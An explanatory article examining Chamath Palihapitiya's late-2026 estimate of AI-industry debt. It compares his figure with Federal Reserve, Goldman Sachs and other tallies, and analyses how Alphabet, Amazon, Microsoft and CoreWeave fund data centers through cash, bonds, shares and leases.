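# Chamath Palihapitiya's warning about $400 billion of AI debt

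## What Palihapitiya said and how AI companies pay for computing

Artificial intelligence runs in data centers, which are buildings full of specialized chips and the equipment that powers and cools them. Their owners pay for most of this before it earns anything. Social Capital Research, the publishing arm of the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, put AI capital expenditure (money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment) at $765 billion for 2026, exceeding that of oil and gas for the first time. Much of that comes from the hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud data centers at the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet. (Sources differ on whether Meta and Oracle belong in the group.) Early in the boom, such companies could pay with cash from their existing businesses. They have since turned to debt as well, a shift that Patterson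 and Mallaby discuss in *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast.

In November 2026 Palihapitiya warned that the big AI companies were using up their cash reserves. He put the debt of the "AI complex" at roughly $340 billion to $400 billion and said it could rise significantly through 2027.

### The November remark

The remark is known from summaries that omit the date, the venue, his exact words, any source for the figure, and which companies make up the "AI complex". His own site doesn't provide these details either. Its list of AI essays up to 18 November includes one on lending, from 9 October, and a November study of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models.

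Even in summary, though, the warning contains three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim that the companies are using up their cash is the easiest to check, because listed companies report their cash and securities every quarter. It is also easy to overstate, because the usual measure is free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure. A company whose free cash flow has halved is still adding to its savings, only more slowly. Its savings shrink when free cash flow turns negative, or when it pays shareholders more than its free cash flow.

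The debt figure is harder to establish. The $400 billion could mean the total owed at a given date or debt issuance, which is new borrowing over a period, and the two would have very different implications. Purchase and lease commitments (signed promises of future payments that may not yet appear as debt on the balance sheet) would add a further, larger sum. The range therefore means little until someone specifies which companies and obligations it covers.

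The forecast for 2027 is the safest of the three, partly because "significantly" has no number attached. Companies that have ordered chips and signed for buildings will have to pay for them, partly with borrowed money. But rising debt is bad news only if the income to service it doesn't rise too, and the forecast does not cover income.

Any of these claims can also be true without the others. A company can borrow heavily and keep its cash, or use up its cash without taking on debt.

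### Palihapitiya's interests and his earlier warnings

Palihapitiya was an early executive at Facebook and founded the investment firm Social Capital in 2011. He co-hosts the All-In Podcast, a talk show about technology, business and politics, and runs 8090, an AI software company that buys large amounts of AI services. In an October post on X, which appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya warns neoclouds are undercapitalized as stranded compute risk grows* (2026), he introduced himself as "someone with a portfolio of energized land assets". These are sites with a power connection, which data center builders need and which he could sell or lease to them.

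These interests partly conflict. As a landowner, he gains if builders keep building, and gains more if they come to believe that electricity is scarcer than chips. As a buyer of AI services, he would benefit from a glut of computing. If lenders retreated, his land would probably lose value, but the software company might benefit from distressed sellers. The debt warning is therefore hard to read as simple salesmanship, though his repeated emphasis on power does serve his interests as a landowner.

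Palihapitiya's record with SPACs bears on how far to trust his market calls. A SPAC, or special purpose acquisition company, is a listed shell that raises money and then looks for a business to merge with. Between 2019 and 2021 he used SPACs to take Virgin Galactic, Opendoor, Clover Health and SoFi public. SPACs sell their shares at $10, and by the end of 2022 all four companies traded below that, though SoFi later recovered. The people who set up a SPAC get their own shares very cheaply, so they can profit from a deal that loses money for later buyers. Readers can check most of the debt figure against company filings instead of relying on his word.

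Traders Union's undated summary, *Corporate money is being spent rapidly, Chamath Palihapitiya points out*, reports his observation that the big technology companies' free cash flow is falling as spending outruns earnings. On 26 August 2026 he predicted that companies that train AI models would face a long "J curve", a stretch of losses before any gain, if customers refuse to pay for the newest and most expensive models. His post, reported in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya flags a payback problem for frontier AI labs* (2026), responded to a chart in which Anthropic's top model brought in only 11% of the company's revenue. In the title of his 9 October essay, he asked whether the AI buildout was creating a bubble in private credit, which means loans made by investment funds and insurers, outside banks and public bond markets. According to webindia123's *AI infrastructure financing boom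 raises risk of private credit bubble* (2026), he answered that the risk to lenders grows if AI investments fail to earn what people expect. 鲍, in *AI泡沫破了吗？* ("Has the AI bubble burst?"), recounts an All-In episode of 17 October in which Palihapitiya identified floating-rate loans as the weak point. On 25 October he called neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI chips, "disorganized and poorly capitalized". He also forecast a turbulent 2027 with a lot of paid-for computing sitting unused, as Diamandis (2026) reports in *The AI Selloff Is a Debt Story*. Four days later he claimed that 1% of companies drive 90% of AI spending, as Lange (2026) reported in *Chamath Says Just 1% of Companies Drive 90% of AI Spending*. On 1 November he returned to electricity, calling it "THE binding constraint" in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath says power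 is the real bottleneck in AI, not chips* (2026).

Palihapitiya was worried about how AI companies had arranged to pay for computing, not about whether AI would disappoint. A company can have more customers than it can serve and still fail if it cannot repay a loan when it falls due. In October, *Chamath Says AGI Is Here* (Alex, 2026) described an interview in which he said that artificial general intelligence may already have arrived, though he was still cautious about stocks. According to 鲍, he and the other three speakers on the 17 October podcast broadly agreed that the recent fall in AI shares was ordinary turbulence and that demand for computing still exceeded supply.

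### Paying from cash

A company that wants a data center can first use its own money. Its cash from operations is what remains of customers' payments each year after it pays wages, electricity bills, suppliers and taxes. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure. The company may also have savings from earlier years, usually in bank deposits and securities it could sell quickly. Net debt is what it owes lenders minus these savings. A company with more savings than loans has negative net debt, or "net cash".

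An invented company shows how these quantities move. It has $100 billion saved and no debt. Its operations bring in $150 billion a year, and it spends $200 billion a year on chips and buildings. Free cash flow is therefore minus $50 billion. Leaving out interest and payments to shareholders, its position develops like this (in billions of dollars):

| End of year | Savings | Total borrowed | Net debt |
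|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | −50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The savings last two years, and after that the company must raise $50 billion every year. Net debt rises by $50 billion a year from the beginning, but the change doesn't appear in the borrowing figures until year three. In this example, the cash claim and the debt claim describe two stages of one process, which is presumably why Palihapitiya put them together.

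The example depends heavily on operating cash staying flat. If it instead grows by 15% a year while capital expenditure stays at $200 billion, operations bring in $172.5 billion in the second year, about $198 billion in the third and $228 billion in the fourth. Savings fall to about $21 billion before recovering, and the company never borrows. If capital expenditure also grows by 25% a year, the second year's shortfall is $77.5 billion, more than the $50 billion still in the bank, and borrowing starts a year earlier than in the table. Most of the dispute over the warning is about whether operating cash or capital expenditure will grow faster, which a debt total for a single month can't show.

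Real companies also have choices that the invented one lacks. Many pay dividends and buy back their own shares, and they can cut the buybacks when money gets tight. They rarely let their savings run out. A treasurer who expects a shortfall in two years will often borrow now, while lenders are willing, and hold the cash. Debt and cash then rise by the same amount, so net debt doesn't change.

Profit, the number that leads most earnings reports, is a poor guide to how much cash a company has left. A company can report record profits in a year when it uses up its savings, because accountants spread the cost of a chip over the years the company expects to use it. If the invented company uses its equipment for five years, the $200 billion it spends in the first year lowers annual profit by only $40 billion, although it has already paid the full amount.

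### Paying with other people's money

Bonds are the simplest way for a large company to raise outside money. The company sells them to investors, pays interest (usually at a fixed rate) and repays the full amount on a set date. AI companies now sell so many bonds that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, cited them as an explanation for a fall in the wider bond market. Patterson and Mallaby consider whether he was right, among other questions.

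New shares bring in money that the company never has to repay, but they leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the business. According to 鲍, Palihapitiya advised Anthropic in October to go public at a valuation of $1 trillion, half of the $2 trillion it was reportedly seeking, and to raise $200 billion to $250 billion at once to secure computing for the years ahead. If the valuation excludes the new money, investors who put in $250 billion would own a fifth of the company at $1 trillion and a ninth at $2 trillion. His advice amounts to giving up that difference to avoid depending on lenders later.

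A company can also lease data centers or chips that someone else builds or buys, and pay for them over several years. American accounting rules put most long leases on the tenant's balance sheet as a lease liability once the lease begins, but many debt totals leave these liabilities out. A lease signed for a building still under construction appears only in the notes to the accounts. These commitments can be large. According to a September essay on Social Capital Research, Anthropic committed $80 billion to rented computing in five days.

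Private credit funds lend directly to a company or a project. Banks pulled back from many kinds of lending after the 2008 financial crisis, and these funds took their place. Axios' *How growing credit risk could pop the AI bubble* (2025) explains that data centers suit the funds because they have a lot of money to invest and like projects that absorb large amounts of it. The Managed Funds Association, the industry's trade body, argues that such loans are comparatively safe. Quoted in Econbrowser's *Private Credit, AI, and Financial Stability* (2025), it points out that the funds hold their loans until repayment and so bear every loss themselves. That gives them a reason to insist on strict covenants, the conditions in a loan contract that limit, for example, how much more the borrower may borrow. The association also cites lower default rates than on similar lending, but that record comes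 largely from loans to ordinary mid-sized companies. Axios cites an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that chips account for over half the cost of a data center. Each new generation of Nvidia chips makes the old ones less valuable, so a lender who takes chips as security needs to be repaid while they still have value.

The special purpose vehicle is harder to see from outside. It is a separate company that exists to own one project or set of assets and borrow against it. An AI company typically takes a minority stake, an investment fund takes the rest, and the vehicle sells bonds and builds the data center. The AI company then rents the building, and the rent pays the bondholders. Meta used a vehicle called Beignet Investor for its Hyperion data center. Beignet sold $27 billion of bonds, and that debt is on Beignet's balance sheet, not Meta's, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AI is more than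 a bubble; it’s a data center debt bomb* (2025). The lenders still depend on Meta because its rent repays them. If a tenant left early, the lenders' share of the loss would depend on the contract, and terms differ from deal to deal.

### What lenders charge

A borrower's interest rate is a benchmark, often the yield on US government bonds, plus a spread, the extra interest that the particular borrower pays. Traders quote spreads in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. Palihapitiya (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Finds a Theoretical Weakness in Post-Quantum Encryption*, a newsletter that also covers the bond market, put the ten-year Treasury yield at 5.07% in the first week of December, up from 4.93% on 30 November. At that yield, a company with a spread of 150 basis points would pay 6.57% on a new ten-year bond. Each additional percentage point on the $50 billion that the invented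 company needs each year costs $500 million a year in interest.

The benchmark can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. In the newsletter, Palihapitiya links the December move to a shortage of spare cash in the banking system and to bond dealers trying to sell a record amount of long-term Treasuries back to the government. This is the background to his 17 October argument that a ten-year yield of 6% would severely strain every business that depends on earning more than it pays to borrow, however good its AI prospects.

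Most floating-rate business loans reset with short-term rates, which can move differently from the ten-year yield. A rise in the ten-year yield to 6% would mainly affect companies that are selling new long-term bonds or refinancing, which means replacing a loan that falls due with a new one at current rates. Interest costs would rise slowly for a hyperscaler with old fixed-rate bonds, while a neocloud that must borrow again next year to finish its buildings would pay the higher rate as soon as it did. Palihapitiya's point is therefore strongest for the weaker borrowers.

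The spread depends on how likely lenders think they are to be repaid. Rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P publish their opinions on this as letter grades called credit ratings. S&P's grades from AAA down to BBB− are investment grade, meaning it considers the borrower relatively unlikely to default. Many pension funds and insurers are allowed to hold few or no bonds rated below investment grade, so a company that falls below it loses some of its lenders and pays the rest higher interest.

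Credit ratings change slowly, so for a daily reading investors look at credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. Suppose protection on a company costs 300 basis points a year, or $300,000 to insure $10 million of its debt. Traders usually assume that lenders recover about 40% after a default and lose the other 60%. Dividing 3% by 0.6 gives an implied chance of default of 5% a year, or a little over one in five across five years. The true chance is normally somewhat lower, because sellers of protection charge extra for taking the risk, and a few anxious buyers can move the price of a thinly traded contract.

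The research firm Bespoke observed in October, in a post that 24/7 Wall St. also carried, that most of the largest technology companies had no credit default swaps trading until late 2025, and that the cost of insuring their debt had risen steadily through 2026. Oracle's contracts are older. *Mind The GAAP* (2025), a post on DSHR's Blog, quotes a report that a measure of the risk on Oracle's debt had reached a three-year high in November 2025, a year before Palihapitiya gave a figure for the whole industry's debt.

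## What the $340 billion to $400 billion figure could count

Palihapitiya's range fits the investment-grade bonds that AI borrowers sold in 2026, and perhaps the net debt of the largest technology companies. It is far too low for everything that AI borrowers owe, and somewhat too high for the bonds that the five biggest cloud companies sold that year.

### What the largest companies owe

The simplest way to get a debt figure is to add up what a chosen list of companies owes lenders. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, did this in its November Financial Stability Report for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and the AI chip designers Broadcom and Nvidia. On 16 November, Fed governor Michael Barr said the debt on these seven balance sheets should pass $800 billion before the end of the year, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg,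 2026). *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the total above $800 billion by the middle of 2026. That doesn't fit Barr's wording, and Barr is the better authority on the Fed's own numbers. On either date, the total is at least twice the top of Palihapitiya's range.

Counting fewer companies would lower the total. The seven companies owe about $114 billion each on average, so Palihapitiya's range would cover three or four companies of average size. *AI's debt bill* (Rijo, 2026) puts Meta's bond debt at roughly $109 billion, and without Meta the other six would still owe about $690 billion. To fit his range, the list would have to lose at least half its debt. It would also still exclude CoreWeave, the other neoclouds and the developers who build data centers for tenants, so "AI complex" would be an odd name for it.

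The total also depends on the date of the balance sheets used. Meta sold $15 billion of dollar bonds in early November and completed a sale of €9 billion more on 12 November. A mid-November total based on September balance sheets would have left out about $25 billion of new debt at Meta alone.

Company totals also include loans unrelated to AI. Broadcom borrowed heavily to buy the software company VMware in 2023, and the Fed's $800 billion includes whatever remains of that debt alongside bonds for data centers.

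### Net debt

The figure could be net debt, which is total debt minus cash and securities. The seven companies would need $400 billion to $460 billion in cash and securities to reduce their combined $800 billion of debt to a net $340 billion to $400 billion. That is plausible for a group that includes Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, and all seven publish their holdings every quarter. A net figure would also fit Palihapitiya's other complaint, that these companies are using up their cash. But the summaries of his remark use the word "debt", and investors usually specify net debt when they mean it.

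If he did mean net debt, the figure is a poor measure of the risk, because one company's cash can't repay another's bonds. If one company has $100 billion in cash and no debt, and a second owes $100 billion and has no cash, their combined net debt is zero, but the second may still fail to repay its lenders. A more useful total would add up the net debt of only the companies that owe more than they hold in cash. It would always be at least as large as the net debt of the whole group.

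Net debt also lags behind borrowing. Meta's November bonds will add to it only as the company spends the money, so a net figure understates borrowing in a year when companies borrow heavily ahead of their spending.

### Debt raised for AI

The Fed also counted loans and bonds by what they pay for, rather than by a list of companies. It estimates that borrowers owed more than $1.1 trillion of public debt tied to "advanced computing" in October, nearly three times the top of Palihapitiya's range.

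Even that is incomplete. As 樊 (2026) explains in *美联储重磅报告* ("Major Fed report"), the money comes through corporate bonds, structured credit and loans to single projects. Large private credit deals make the exact total harder to measure.

It is harder to decide which debt counts as AI debt. If a company spends all its operating cash on data centers and then sells a $30 billion bond to buy back its own shares, the bond's stated purpose has nothing to do with AI, but the company would not have needed to borrow without the data centers. A researcher can count every bond from a list of AI companies, only bonds whose stated purpose is AI, or only debt tied to a particular building or batch of chips. Each rule misses some AI debt. A count of Meta's own bonds, for example, would leave out the $27 billion that Beignet borrowed for Meta's Hyperion data center, though a count of debt tied to buildings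 would include it.

Published estimates of AI's share of the bond market show how much the choice matters. The Fed attributes about 31% of the investment-grade debt issued by nonfinancial companies in 2026 to advanced computing, up from less than 6% in 2023. The Wall Street Journal's figure, cited in IEEE ComSoc's *AI Debt Wave Implications* (2026), is 49% of all new investment-grade bonds. If that base includes banks, as the wording suggests, the 49% applies to a larger market, so the Journal's AI total must be more than one and a half times the Fed's. Part of the gap may come from utilities, which IEEE ComSoc counts as AI borrowers because they borrow to supply data centers with power.

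### New borrowing in 2026

Tallies of new borrowing come closest to Palihapitiya's range, although the largest is three times the smallest. The largest is the Fed's, at more than $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) compares the Fed's tally with a market estimate of $599 billion and explains that the two count different types of deals. The Fed includes public deals and Rule 144A securities, which companies sell privately to large institutions that can then trade them with each other. It excludes Section 4(a)(2) private placements, which a borrower sells directly to a few investors. The $599 billion estimate may well therefore include deals that the Fed's tally omits.

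A narrower count in the same article puts AI-related investment-grade bonds at about $368 billion, which is within his range. Bonds from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone total between $228 billion and $296 billion, which is below it.

Goldman Sachs has given at least three different totals. The largest is $489 billion of AI-related debt worldwide in 2026. Press accounts say it counts bonds and loans through September, and they give $322 billion for all of 2025. The September date is doubtful, because 金融界's *高盛披露AI相关债务发行达4890亿美元* (2026), a short machine-written item, had already reported the same figure of $489 billion on 22 July. Press accounts also say Bloomberg counted almost $500 billion by mid-October.

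The other two Goldman totals come from Jeffrey Papai, a credit trader at the bank. In September he put AI-related bond sales for the year so far at about $300 billion, according to 卜 (2026) in *高盛警告* ("Goldman warns"). In October he counted only deals of $3 billion or more since September 2025 and found 23, worth $378 billion in total, according to 鉅亨網's *高盛示警* (2026) ("Goldman sounds the alarm"). None of the 23 came in September or October 2026, the first two months in a row without such a deal since the AI buildout began.

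Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan estimates that the five hyperscalers, including Meta and Oracle, and Nvidia had issued about $320 billion in debt in 2026. His estimate includes debt issued by special purpose vehicles that lease data centers to these companies.

| What the figure counts | Whose figure | Date | Billions of dollars | Compared with $340–400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related public debt still owed | Federal Reserve | October | over 1,100 | above |
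| All debt of seven technology companies | Federal Reserve | end of 2026 (expected) | over 800 | above |
| New AI-related borrowing in 2026 | Federal Reserve | October | over 680 | above |
| New AI-related borrowing in 2026 | market estimate in EconoTimes | November | 599 | above |
| New AI-related borrowing in 2026 | Bloomberg | mid-October | almost 500 | above |
| New AI-related borrowing in 2026 | Goldman Sachs | July or September | 489 | above |
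| AI deals of $3 billion or more since September 2025 | Papai, Goldman Sachs | mid-October | 378 | inside |
| New investment-grade AI bonds in 2026 | market estimate in EconoTimes | November | about 368 | inside |
| New debt of five hyperscalers and Nvidia in 2026 | Cembalest, JPMorgan | September | about 320 | below |
| New AI-related bonds in 2026 | Papai, Goldman Sachs | September | about 300 | below |
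| New bonds of five hyperscalers in 2026 | market estimate in EconoTimes | November | 228–296 | below |

Some of these figures were out of date by the time Palihapitiya spoke. Adding Meta's November sales would raise the JPMorgan count to about $345 billion, just inside his range, and Papai's count of large deals from $378 billion to slightly over $400 billion. The $368 billion of investment-grade bonds falls between them. All three tallies measure roughly the same thing, recent borrowing by large, creditworthy companies, and together they nearly span his range. This could be a coincidence, but no other reading of his number matches published figures so easily.

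Palihapitiya said that the debt could rise significantly through 2027. That fits a running total better than the amount borrowed in 2026, which will be final on 31 December. If he mistook a year's borrowing for the total owed, he understated the debt by a wide margin.

This reading also leaves out most of what he had been worrying about. In October he warned about neoclouds and floating-rate loans, and a tally of investment-grade bonds contains hardly any of either. The broader tallies, which add high-yield bonds (those rated below investment grade), run from $570 billion to $680 billion. That is $200 billion to $310 billion more than the investment-grade count, and the difference includes weaker companies' bonds.

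### Why $811 billion of borrowing is not $811 billion of debt

Goldman's reported totals for 2025 and 2026 add up to $811 billion, over 21 months if the September date is right and under 19 if the July one is. These totals track issuance, which counts each deal at full size when the borrower signs it and subtracts nothing afterwards, so their sum is not what AI borrowers now owe.

A developer might sign a $10 billion construction loan in 2025 and draw $6 billion of it. In 2026, with the building nearly finished, it might sell a $10 billion bond, use $6 billion of the proceeds to repay the loan, and cancel the rest of the loan. The tally would then be $20 billion, although the developer would owe only $10 billion. Refinancing accounts for $6 billion of the difference, and the undrawn part of the loan accounts for the other $4 billion. Ordinary repayments would widen the gap.

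A count that starts in January 2025 also leaves out some of today's debt, such as a 2024 bond that the borrower has not yet repaid.

For $811 billion to have shrunk to $400 billion, borrowers would have had to repay, refinance or leave undrawn more than half of it in less than two years. The big companies can't have repaid much of their share at maturity, because their bonds have long terms. Papai puts the debt of hyperscalers and chipmakers that matures in 2027 and 2028 at only about $45 billion, compared with the $300 billion of AI bonds he had counted for part of 2026. More than half of the euro bonds that Meta sold in November mature in 2038 or later. Construction loans and loans secured by chips are repaid or refinanced sooner, so the double counting of those loans could be substantial.

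The Fed estimates that borrowers still owe over $1.1 trillion in public debt tied to AI. That is well above the $811 billion, and private credit would add to it. If borrowers still owe all of the $680 billion they raised in 2026, about 60% of the total is less than a year old. If Palihapitiya's figure measures outstanding debt, it leaves out nearly two-thirds of the Fed's total.

### CoreWeave's two totals

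The same problem arises with a single company's debt. On the October podcast, Palihapitiya put CoreWeave's debt at about $35 billion. Less than two weeks later, Diamandis put its loans and lease obligations together at more than $50 billion. The leases presumably explain most of the difference, since CoreWeave rents data centers and borrows to buy the chips inside them.

The $50 billion figure, which includes the leases, is better for judging whether CoreWeave can meet its bills. Rent is as fixed a cost as interest, and a company that stops paying it loses the building that houses the chips it earns money from. An estimate of how much bondholders and banks could lose would start from the $35 billion, which leaves the leases out, because a landlord whose tenant fails gets the building back and can look for another tenant.

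Counting leases as debt makes CoreWeave look less safe. Palihapitiya said the company had assets of $78 billion to $80 billion, and he took some comfort from how well they covered its debt. Its $35 billion of loans equal about 45% of those assets, and adding its leases raises the share to over 60%.

Even the $35 billion is ambiguous. In 鲍's transcript, the host, Jason Calacanis, says that CoreWeave has raised more than $35 billion, meaning what it has borrowed in the past. Palihapitiya then uses about the same number for what it owes. He adds that the company must borrow another $35 billion to fund contracts it has already signed. If none of that went to repaying old loans, its debt would reach $70 billion even if it signed no new customers.

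Palihapitiya left leases out when he described CoreWeave, which is weak evidence that his November figure of $340 billion to $400 billion for the whole industry also covers only loans and bonds. Adding leases raises CoreWeave's total by at least 43%. A 43% increase would raise his range to roughly $490 billion to $570 billion, although companies that own more of their buildings would see a smaller rise.

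### Commitments that are not yet debt

The leases in CoreWeave's larger total are obligations it already carries. The seven companies in the Fed's report have also signed more than $1 trillion of leases that haven't started. Separately, the Fed counts more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts, which require a buyer to pay for an agreed quantity whether or not it uses it, and residual value guarantees, which are promises to cover the shortfall if an asset is worth less than expected. These sums exclude Anthropic's purchase commitments because it isn't one of the seven. EconoTimes reports that the Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including both debt and commitments.

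That is about ten times Palihapitiya's upper figure, but the Fed warns that its $3 trillion is undiscounted and can't be compared directly with debt. For example, a lease at $1 billion a year for 15 years counts as $15 billion, but at an interest rate of 6.5%, a company could cover all the payments by setting aside about $9.4 billion today.

The total is also a maximum. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the total from the seven companies' filings and found that most of it was their own leases and orders. Guarantees for other companies made up about 4%. Nvidia's largest guarantee covers up to $105 billion for a campus in Ohio and shrinks over 20 years. Nvidia would have to pay only if the tenant became insolvent or failed to pay.

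Lichtenberg explains that developers use the big companies' leases to finance construction. Adding the commitments to the industry's debt would therefore count much of the cost of the same buildings twice, once in the tenant's lease and again in the developer's loan.

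## Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft: spending against cash

Palihapitiya's claim that the big AI companies are using up their cash fits Amazon best. In the 12 months to September 2026, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more on property and equipment than its operations brought in. Alphabet has also been spending more than it takes in, but only since the spring, and Microsoft still has cash left over. But a company can cover a shortfall without using its savings. In the September quarter, Alphabet raised more than four times its shortfall by selling bonds and shares.

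### Where the cash went

Amazon's operations are bringing in more cash than ever. Operating cash flow for the 12 months rose 29% to $168.3 billion (Amazon, 2026), but capital expenditure rose much faster. In the table below, Amazon's capital expenditure is its reported operating cash flow minus its reported free cash flow. The Alphabet figures are taken or calculated from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026).

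| Billions of dollars | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 12 months to September 2024 | 112.7 | 65.0 | 47.7 |
| Amazon, 12 months to September 2025 | 130.7 | 115.9 | 14.8 |
| Amazon, 12 months to March 2026 | 148.5 | 147.3 | 1.2 |
| Amazon, 12 months to September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |
| Alphabet, quarter to September 2025 | 48.4 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
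| Alphabet, quarter to September 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Alphabet, 12 months to September 2026 | 179.5 | 159.8 | 19.7 |

Amazon's operating cash flow grew by about half in two years from its reported 2024 level, while its capital expenditure more than tripled. Most of the decline in free cash flow is recent. Amazon's 12-month figure for March 2026 was still just above zero. Capital expenditure in the September quarter was $75.9 billion, or about $825 million a day, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* ("Cash flow 'burned through': Amazon's earnings call"). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, still plans to spend $220 billion in 2026. The plan in February was $200 billion, and Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025, according to D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026). Amazon expects to spend "significantly" more again in 2027.

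Alphabet's shortfall is newer and partly temporary. In the September quarter its operating profit, or profit before interest and tax, rose 30% to $40.6 billion, but its operating cash flow fell 13%. The main reason was working capital, which is roughly the money tied up in unsold goods and unpaid customer bills, minus the bills the company hasn't yet paid. Working capital absorbed $17.4 billion in the quarter, after contributing $3.8 billion a year earlier. Without that outflow, free cash flow would have been about $8.4 billion instead of minus $9.1 billion.

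Alphabet should recover some of that money. Its inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September, and it now sells complete systems built around its TPUs, the AI chips it designs. If the inventory is for those sales, customers will eventually pay for it.

Even so, the December quarter will probably be worse. In July, S&P Global (2026) reported that Alphabet had raised its 2026 capital expenditure plan from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. Alphabet had spent $132 billion by the end of September, which leaves $63–73 billion for the last three months. If operations bring in $42.4 billion, the quarterly average for the year so far, Alphabet will be $21–31 billion short. Its 12-month free cash flow is positive only because it includes about $24.5 billion from the last quarter of 2025, which will drop out of the 12-month total in the next report.

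Microsoft is the exception. Its free cash flow stayed positive in the September quarter, and its capital expenditure rose 30% to $45.2 billion, less than the $50.7 billion analysts had expected. 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) ("Microsoft beats expectations across the board") contrasts this with the other hyperscalers. Microsoft put 49% of its revenue into capital expenditure, compared with Alphabet's 40%, so greater caution doesn't explain the difference. Microsoft can afford to spend more of each dollar because it keeps about half of its revenue as operating profit, while Alphabet keeps about a third.

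Greater use of leases would be a less flattering explanation, but the September figures suggest Microsoft moved away from them. Its capital expenditure includes finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases on credit. These take little cash at the start, so a shift towards them would make free cash flow look healthier than it is. In the September figures, finance leases made up a smaller share of the total, which is partly why Microsoft's cash payments for property and equipment grew faster than its overall capital expenditure. Ordinary rent is different because it comes out of operating cash flow as Microsoft pays it.

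Microsoft's savings may not be growing, though, because its *FY27 Q1* lists $10.2 billion of dividends and share repurchases in the quarter. Microsoft also expects capital expenditure of more than $50 billion in the December quarter, according to 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉* ("Microsoft's latest results are out"). It forecasts about $170 billion for the year, down from its earlier forecast of $175 billion.

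### How Alphabet and Amazon fill the gap

In the September quarter, Alphabet raised $41.1 billion by selling $28.7 billion of notes (a type of bond) and $12.4 billion of new shares. Its free cash flow was negative $9.1 billion, which left $32 billion of the money raised for dividends, repayments of old debt, acquisitions and savings. The share sales alone more than covered the shortfall, so if Alphabet had made no other payments, its net debt would have fallen by about $3 billion despite its heavy borrowing.

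Alphabet's shareholders are paying for much of the buildout. The company was still buying back its own shares a year earlier, but it bought none in the September quarter. Rijo reports that it has raised $84.75 billion of equity in 2026, and $10 billion of that reportedly came from Berkshire Hathaway, the conglomerate Warren Buffett built. The $84.75 billion is far more than Alphabet has needed so far, because its free cash flow for the first nine months was about minus $5 billion. It is roughly three or four times the likely shortfall in the December quarter. The new equity leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of any profit that AI brings.

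Alphabet has also sold a 100-year bond. At an interest rate of 6%, a promise to repay $1,000 in a century is worth about $3 today, so buyers of such a bond are paying almost entirely for the interest. These bonds suit insurers and pension funds, which have their own payments to make decades from now. Alphabet benefits because it won't have to refinance the debt for a century. The buyers take the interest-rate risk. If market rates rose from 6% to 7%, a 6% bond of this length would lose about 14% of its value, while Alphabet's payments would stay the same.

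Alphabet owes the money on its 100-year bond as a company, so lenders don't have to rely on its chips alone for repayment. Search and YouTube bring in cash whatever happens to a particular batch of servers. Without other sources of repayment, the length of the debt would be alarming, because the chips may last six years and Alphabet could go through 16 generations of servers before it repays the bond.

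After the quarter ended, Alphabet kept borrowing. On 2 November it was raising another €6 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Alphabet taps European debt markets for a €6 billion bond sale* (2026). The article suggests that euro debt helps to offset the company's costs in Europe. Euro bonds also reach investors who buy few dollar bonds. This helps because Alphabet sells debt so often that each new dollar bond competes with its earlier ones, and buyers may ask for a higher spread.

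Amazon has also spread its borrowing across US dollars, Canadian dollars and Swiss francs. Alphabet could free up cash by stopping its buybacks, but Amazon has less room to do this because it has never paid a dividend and has rarely bought back shares. Amazon's borrowing costs are still small compared with its earnings. If it had borrowed the whole $42.4 billion at 6.57%, the rate in the earlier example of a ten-year bond, the interest would be about $2.8 billion a year, a tenth of its operating profit in the September quarter alone.

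### Debt compared with profit

Lenders usually compare a company's debt with its annual profit, and its profit with its annual interest bill. Alphabet shows how far the richest companies are from trouble on both measures. At the rate of its latest quarter, it would earn $162 billion of operating profit a year. If it owed $114 billion, the average for the seven companies in the Fed's count, that would equal about eight months of operating profit. At 6.57%, interest on that debt would be $7.5 billion a year, which operating profit would cover nearly 22 times.

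Even if Alphabet alone owed $400 billion, the top of Palihapitiya's range for the whole "AI complex", its annual operating profit would be six times the interest of about $26 billion. Lenders usually start to worry when that ratio falls to about two or three. The debt itself would equal two and a half years of operating profit.

These ratios make Alphabet look stronger than it is in one respect, because its profit doesn't yet reflect most of what it has spent. In the September quarter it charged $8.4 billion of depreciation on property and equipment against its profit, but it spent $51.4 billion on new assets. S&P Global reports that about 60% of the 2026 plan is for servers and the rest is for data centers and networking equipment. If the servers last six years and everything else lasts 20, a year of spending at $200 billion adds about $24 billion to annual depreciation. Alphabet would need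 15% growth in operating profit to offset the added depreciation. Its operating profit has been growing at twice that rate, but the company has less room to absorb higher costs than its 22-fold interest cover suggests, and it will have even less if it spends more in 2027, as it says it will.

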